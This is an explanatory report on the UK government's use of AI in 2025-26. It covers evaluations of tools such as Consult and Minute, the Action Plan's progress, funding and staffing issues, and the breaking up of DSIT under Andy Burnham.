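i.AI compared Consult's labels with reviewers' using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed themes and wrong ones. The formula is twice the number of matching themes, divided by that same number plus the errors of both kinds. If Consult assigns themes A and B, and a reviewer decides on A, B and C, there are two matches and one omission, so the score is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8.

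Consult's first test on a live consultation covered Scottish plans to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 0.76. Reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 60% of responses and took a median of 23 seconds to check each one. Consult was poor at detecting when a theme was missing from the list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, compared with 793 times by the reviewers, who sometimes used it by mistake or just to record a negative opinion. The reviewers also found approving the themes slow and mentally tiring.

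In a later and much larger test, reported in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked 87,738 responses on DWP's plans to reform disability benefits. Agreement between Consult and a single reviewer scored 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. Reviewers made no changes to 73% of responses, and the median check took 19 seconds. i.AI found no difference in Consult's accuracy between responses from people with and without a disability.

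i.AI concluded that Consult's labelling was at least as good as people's. The design of the test favours that result, because every reviewer saw Consult's labels before making a decision. Busy people tend to accept a reasonable suggestion. There is also a less obvious problem. A reviewer who starts from Consult's labels differs from Consult only by their own edits, but two reviewers who start from the same labels differ from each other by both sets of edits. Consult could therefore come out closer to each reviewer than the reviewers are to each other, even if it is no better than a person.

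A blind test, in which people label responses without seeing the software's answers, avoids this. The Department for Transport developed a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) evaluation* covers tests done both blind and with reviewers who could see and amend the tool's work.

Consult's results are still useful for its main purpose, showing ministers the most common arguments. In the DWP test, the reviewers' edits moved each theme by only half a place in the rankings on average. However, i.AI left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, and a rare objection can also matter, such as a legal flaw that only one charity has spotted. The 19 seconds is the time it takes to check Consult's labels. Measuring how much time the tool saves would also require timing a team working without it.

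### Minute, Extract and the tools that closed

There is much less evidence for i.AI's other tools. Minute records a meeting, transcribes it and drafts a summary. In early tests in central government, it cut the time needed to write up a one-hour meeting by an hour, according to *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries*, a government case study. The archived copy from September 2026 still describes the full analysis as "forthcoming".

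i.AI also tried Minute with 400 users in 22 councils. The Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* reports that 91% of the councils gave high ratings to the regular calls in which they compared notes. That is a good sign for the way i.AI ran the pilot, but it does not measure the software.

In independent research on similar products, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils. Many reported saving time, but they disagreed widely about how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for checking them (Eichler, 2026, *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*). An error in a child protection record could affect where a child lives.

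The housing ministry planned a better test for Local Transcribe, a tool it was building for council housing teams. In MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), the developers promised to find out how long officers already spent on case notes and to keep checking the tool for accuracy and bias. That baseline would let a council compare recorded times before and after it adopted the tool, instead of asking staff to guess how much time they had saved.

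The UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* reports that the planning tool Extract takes under a minute to do a job that takes one to two hours manually. That figure came from early testing and has no accompanying error rate. Extract may well save most of the time, but a planning officer who has to check a boundary against a faded map will need more than a minute.

By May 2026 DSIT had closed several of the tools. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told MPs that some had been useful experiments but that "more modern, widely available platforms" had overtaken them. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) lists four closures. DSIT does not appear to have reversed any of them later in the year.

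| Tool | Purpose | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Sorting consultation responses | Development continuing |
| Extract | Digitising planning documents | Development continuing |
| Minute | Transcribing and summarising meetings | Available as open-source code |
| Redbox | Summarising policy and preparing briefings | Closed |
| Parlex | Searching parliamentary debates | Closed |
| Caddy | Helping Citizens Advice staff answer questions | Closed |
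| Medguard | Supporting pharmacists | Closed |

Civil servants could now get much the same help from a commercial product, so the government had less reason to maintain Redbox. Its closure is therefore weak evidence about whether drafting tools save time.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique

In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute published a briefing by Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies on claims about AI and public sector productivity. They warned that a single estimate could influence billions of pounds of spending and whole departments' workforce plans (Markson, 2026, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*). Most of the studies they reviewed measured time or cost but not whether services became better or fairer. Many also left out the lifetime cost of the technology.

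Their colleague Parker (2026), in *Measuring up*, adds that people are very bad at estimating how they spend their time, and that some surveys do not let them answer that a task took longer. GDS's Copilot survey is one of these, though Parker did not single out any study. Parker also objects to headline figures without ranges, to the influence of AI companies on research, and to pilots that nobody follows up.

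DWP and DBT avoided some of these faults. DWP published confidence intervals, and DBT counted time lost as well as time saved. But DWP's intervals cover only chance variation in the sample. They don't include the uncertainty from its choice of adjustments, and those adjustments nearly doubled the estimate.

Parker also pointed out that saved time can make a service worse. Some managers of social workers implied that they might use it to increase caseloads. That would look like higher productivity, and a study that measured only minutes saved would miss the harm. Larger caseloads could drive staff out through stress or leave them less time to do the job safely.

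### Newer models and redesigned services

The Copilot trials may understate what AI can do now, because they took place between October 2024 and March 2025 and models have improved considerably since. Copilot's poor results in Excel and PowerPoint are especially likely to be out of date. Partway through the GDS trial, Microsoft added agents, which are assistants that an organisation can tailor to its own data, but GDS left them out of its analysis. Some users also had little time to learn Copilot, because they received their licences a month late and lost part of December to Christmas.

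Better models do not fix the measurement problems. Even if an assistant saved an hour a day instead of 26 minutes, a department would still have to find out what its staff did with the hour.

The other argument for optimism is that giving each official an assistant is a weak test of AI, because it speeds up steps in a process that otherwise stays the same. A redesigned service might remove those steps, for example by filling in a tenant's housing application during a phone call. The gain could be much larger, but so could the cost and the damage from errors, and the Copilot results cannot be used to predict any of these.

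By June 2026, the Government Digital Service (GDS) had reviewed a year of AI projects. *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reported that teams had struggled to show value early on and that departments were duplicating each other's work. GDS planned to support fewer, larger projects. Its evidence of success included AI summaries of more than 150,000 probation meetings. This figure shows that staff were using the tools, but not how much time they saved or how good the summaries were.

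Researchers can measure a whole process more directly. For the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity*, the Alan Turing Institute worked with the Department for Transport to find repetitive tasks where generative AI might help, such as answering staff questions about recruitment. An evaluator can count how many questions a team answers and how many answers are right, measure how long people wait, and compare the results with the cost.

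Published evidence on newer systems in government was still scarce in 2026. GDS was testing an AI assistant for GOV.UK that it had developed with the American company Anthropic. Asked in a parliamentary question in March how the assistant affected user satisfaction, helpline calls and the accuracy of the information people received, Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, replied that the pilot would end soon and an evaluation would follow.

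## What was delivered, and what became of the programme

On 29 January 2026, a year after Clifford's plan, the government announced that it had met 38 of his 50 actions. Liz Kendall, by then technology secretary, called this three-quarters of the plan in her foreword to the official progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026). The report's introduction says, more exactly, that the government had met "our commitments against" 38 actions.

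DSIT had promised only to explore or scope some of Clifford's ideas, and it could meet such a commitment by finishing a study. The total of 38 therefore does not mean that 38 of his ideas were in operation. DSIT did not define "met" in the progress report or count the public-sector actions separately, though it published the status of each action on an online dashboard.

Clifford wanted a central team to scan for useful AI, starting from what users need. DSIT listed as an achievement that i.AI had set up an "AI scan function", which speeds up procurement by giving companies a single point of contact. This helps a firm with something to sell more than it helps a hospital that has a problem and doesn't know what to buy.

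The other example is Minute, the meeting transcription tool. DSIT said it had "scaled" Minute to 1,000 officials in 22 councils, about 45 per council. That was up from 400 users, but by "scale" Clifford had meant national use. The housing ministry was developing Minute into a service for every council, so a wider rollout no longer depended on i.AI alone.

The trade association techUK, which represents technology companies, noticed the same pattern across the plan. In *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026), it welcomed the update and found the most progress in planning computing capacity, choosing sites for data centres and setting up new institutions. Work to expand AI pilots nationwide and make AI part of daily public services was still under way. Many of techUK's members would profit from faster adoption, but its reading of the dashboard fits the examples above.

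The largest public-sector figure in the progress report is for the NHS, where AI assisted with 2.4 million chest X-rays, a third of the total. The fund that paid for this predates Clifford's plan. DSIT counted scans, so the figure does not show how many patients got an earlier diagnosis. In an infographic published the same day, DSIT also claimed that new AI tools had cut the time needed to spot fraud risks by 80%, but did not give the original time.

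### The roadmap and its first six months

DSIT had promised a Government Digital and AI Roadmap by summer 2025. It published one in January 2026, and ministers told Parliament that it was their plan to 2030. Much of it concerns ordinary digital services such as the GOV.UK app, tax accounts and a national digital ID. The AI chapter covers the trials that the government called "exemplars", the Humphrey tools, AI in schools and guidance on responsible use.

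In *The government needs to set out how it will achieve its vision*, Dunlop and Rowland of the Institute for Government, a think tank, pointed out that a Labour government had promised personalised digital services in 2005 and that a 2013 strategy had promised them again. They liked some of the practical measures, including a survey of the government's old IT systems and a new GDS team to work with councils, but found most of the government's document "a disjointed series of case studies". For example, digital ID was supposed to join services together, but the document's only next step was a consultation.

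Some of the promises are also hard to break. CustomerFirst, a new unit in GDS, for example, is meant to transform "up to four" important services by March 2028. It started with the driver licensing agency.

DSIT reported its own delays in the UK government's *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026), which covers January to March. The department said it had postponed early work on a National Digital Exchange, a portal where public bodies would find shared tools and AI. It had also dropped a planned guide to buying AI responsibly and would put the material on the AI Knowledge Hub instead. A panel of outside advisers on responsible AI had met for the first time.

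The quarterly report's one impressive result has little to do with AI. A monitoring service introduced under the Blueprint had cut the average time to fix serious security weaknesses in public-sector websites from nearly two months to just over a week. Officials could measure this because they knew when each weakness was found and when it was fixed. They had no such measures for most of the roadmap, and promised a first set in the next quarterly report.

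By July, progress was mixed. Trendall (2026), in *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?*, asked officials about each commitment. Officials had launched a scheme to bring technical staff back to work after a career break, a register of suppliers and a new service to check digital projects. A strategy for buying technology, due in March, was under review to fit "refreshed priorities" and had no new date. Extract, the planning tool, had been due to reach every council by spring, but officials would say only that its rollout was "ongoing".

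The table compares some of the original pledges with the position in the first half of 2026.

| Pledge | Deadline | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Government Digital and AI Roadmap | Summer 2025 | Published in January 2026 |
| One or two pilot tools expanded | Summer 2025 | Minute had 1,000 users by January 2026 |
| Extract available to all councils | Spring 2026 | Rollout still under way in July |
| Digital leaders on executive committees and boards | 2026 | Expected from the end of 2026, but not compulsory |
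| Digital version of paper and card credentials | End of 2027 | Veterans' card launched |
| One in ten civil servants in digital roles | March 2030 | Workforce strategy still to come |
| AI tutors for 450,000 children | None given | Companies invited to help build them |

Under the Blueprint, departments were to publish annual figures on their digital performance, including their use of AI. By July 2026 the plan was instead for departments to share the figures with each other from August, and for ministers to have to answer for the results in regular reviews. Trendall could not establish whether the public would see the figures. Peer pressure may work inside government, but MPs and auditors can do little with the figures unless they are published.

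### Money, staff and suppliers

The 2025 Spending Review provided some of the money that the Blueprint had lacked, including more than £100 million for the National Data Library, and GDS received an extra £117.2 million for 2026–27. That increase is less than 0.5% of the roughly £26 billion the public sector spends on digital technology each year. Departments, councils and the NHS still controlled nearly all the money available for changing services.

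One of the main complaints in *Rewiring the state*, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's report of June 2026, was that nobody in government could say exactly where the £26 billion went. The MPs concluded that the government had no detailed, measurable plan for the digital state it had promised. They asked GDS to make every department and public body disclose its digital spending each year, under rules written with the Treasury and the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog.

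They also objected to the kind of money departments received. Capital budgets pay for assets, such as a new computer system, while resource budgets pay for day-to-day costs, including most salaries. Only 43–46% of digital spending came from resource budgets, and the committee wanted 75% by the end of the Spending Review period, because modern software needs continual work. People must check an AI tool's answers, replace the underlying model when a better one appears and fix what breaks, and a department with money only for the launch will struggle to pay them. Since September 2025 the government had been testing three new ways to fund digital work, including staged payments for new technology and for services already in use.

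Staffing was a related problem. The public sector has about 100,000 digital professionals, and the committee found too few of them in senior posts. Contractors accounted for 40% of staff costs and earned three times as much as civil servants. If both figures describe the same group of workers, contractors made up only about 18% of it, and replacing them all at civil service rates would cut the pay bill by about a quarter. But many contractors would not work for that pay. Laura Gilbert, the former head of i.AI, told the committee that salaries had to be high enough that people "do not feel stupid for taking the job".

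The MPs also worried that the state depended heavily on some suppliers, and named Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Yet the government's AI Commercial Strategy of January 2026 favoured buying from the market, and the closure of several i.AI tools in May followed the same logic. Buying is often cheaper than maintaining a tool built in-house, and the product may well be better. But each purchase can tie a department more closely to a large supplier, unless the contract makes it easy to leave.

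Weak data security could do even more damage to plans for AI, because the useful tools need access to personal records. The committee cited the 2022 breach at the Ministry of Defence that exposed thousands of Afghan nationals, and the appearance of datasets from UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' health data, on Chinese shopping sites. It asked for a public tracker of security measures, updated every quarter, that would name the departments failing to follow basic practice. The MPs thought all these problems could be overcome, but complained that the government had not yet "properly identified or addressed" them.

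### Could GDS make departments change?

GDS could refuse some spending, but it could not order a department to redesign how it handles benefit claims or asylum cases. The committee thought this left the centre too weak, and that Starmer had made things worse by moving GDS in 2024. The MPs wrote that delays from the move and shifting priorities had "hamstrung delivery" of the Blueprint (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). They believed the digital centre should have stayed in the Cabinet Office.

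They asked the government to give GDS clear political and technical leadership where it was rather than move it back, because another reorganisation so late in the parliament seemed unrealistic to them. They also wanted a Government Chief Digital Officer with the rank of permanent secretary, the most senior official in a department. Someone at that rank could argue as an equal with the heads of the tax authority or the Home Office.

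The government had a reasonable reply. Ian Murray, the digital government minister, told MPs in March 2026 that it had brought digital, data and AI teams into one centre, launched the GOV.UK app and enabled 13.2 million people to prove their identity through One Login, according to DSIT. He said the roadmap held departments accountable for progress. GDS was also gaining influence over spending. It had put requests for digital spending approval on a new online service, and it and the Treasury were due to extend new digital checks to every kind of spending control around the end of 2026.

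These powers are better at preventing mistakes than at producing change. A spending control can stop a department from buying a bad system, but it has no effect on a department that prefers to keep its paper forms and so submits nothing for approval. One Login succeeded in a different way, because GDS could build it once and offer it to everybody. Minute and Extract could spread in the same way. Services that need new rules, jobs and software at once are much harder to change from outside, and they account for a large part of the gains ministers hoped for.

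The government's reply to the committee was due on 20 July 2026, the day Starmer left office. It is unclear whether the reply was ever sent. The department responsible for it was being dismantled within two days.

### The break-up of DSIT

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in his first week as prime minister. The government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published on 22 July, set out where DSIT's work would go. AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, went to the Cabinet Office. GDS went to the culture department, which became the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Most science and innovation work joined an enlarged business department.

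Burnham also created an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the taskforce would carry out the government's AI strategy and lead AI adoption across the public sector. Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister at DSIT, would lead it and attend Cabinet. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser who had been science minister under Starmer, would chair it and report directly to Burnham.

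Neither announcement mentions i.AI, but it probably moved to the culture department. Dunlop noted in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that i.AI was by then part of GDS. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* cites an internal document, which DSIT confirmed, that sent GDS and its product teams to the culture department. If i.AI went with them, the government's own builders of AI tools now work for a different department from the minister responsible for getting public bodies to use AI.

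The argument for the change is that a large ministry takes more of a risk in ignoring a team that answers to the prime minister. DSIT was a young department that had sometimes struggled to win the support of others, and large ministries could ignore it with few consequences. The Cabinet Office compared the taskforce to the one that secured Covid vaccines, which it cited as proof of what a small unit with clear accountability can do.

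The comparison with vaccines is limited. The Vaccine Taskforce had to obtain one kind of product in an emergency, and it was obvious whether it had succeeded. Getting AI into public services means changing thousands of routines in organisations with their own budgets and managers, many of which do not answer to a Whitehall minister. Accountability is also less clear. The AI taskforce reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, its chair reports to Burnham, and it is based with Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State.

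Dunlop called the break-up a mistake. She accepted that DSIT had lacked clout at first, but thought it was starting to establish itself and that Burnham should have backed it instead of starting again. Reorganisations like this can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new IT, pay adjustments and lost work, which would be more than GDS's entire funding increase for the year. She also doubted that moving to the centre of government would be enough, since GDS had struggled to get departments to change when it was in the Cabinet Office. Three ministries with broader responsibilities would now have to coordinate the work DSIT had done.

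Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, also said in August that the receiving departments might lack the capacity to give these subjects enough attention. She expected her committee to look into the effects in the autumn. Burnham had done half of what the committee wanted by moving AI adoption to the Cabinet Office, where the MPs thought the whole digital centre belonged. But he moved GDS, which holds most of the technical staff and the common services, further from the centre of government than before.

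That split is the most serious objection to the new arrangement. The taskforce can tell a department to use AI, but it will often need GDS to connect the data, check the spending or provide the login. The two could work well together if Narayan and the culture secretary agree on priorities, but under DSIT a single secretary of state could settle any disagreement.

### Late 2026

Romeo, the most senior official in the civil service, added leading its adoption of AI to her published objectives at the start of November, according to *Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall* (Hill, 2026). This at least gives MPs one person to question, but Joe Hill, who works for the think tank Re:State, warned that civil servants were "world-weary after years of over-promised and under-delivered reforms".

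Romeo gave her first annual lecture, *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (2026), at the London School of Economics on 10 November, with Burnham and Haigh in the audience. She said that the civil service of the future "must look very different" and that a major modernisation had begun.

Despite criticism of the £45 billion estimate, the government repeated it in the January 2026 roadmap as "potential savings and productivity benefits", as HTN's *Roadmap for modern digital government sets out key aims* (2026) reports. When Burnham's government announced the break-up of DSIT and the new taskforce that July, it put no figure on the gains from AI.
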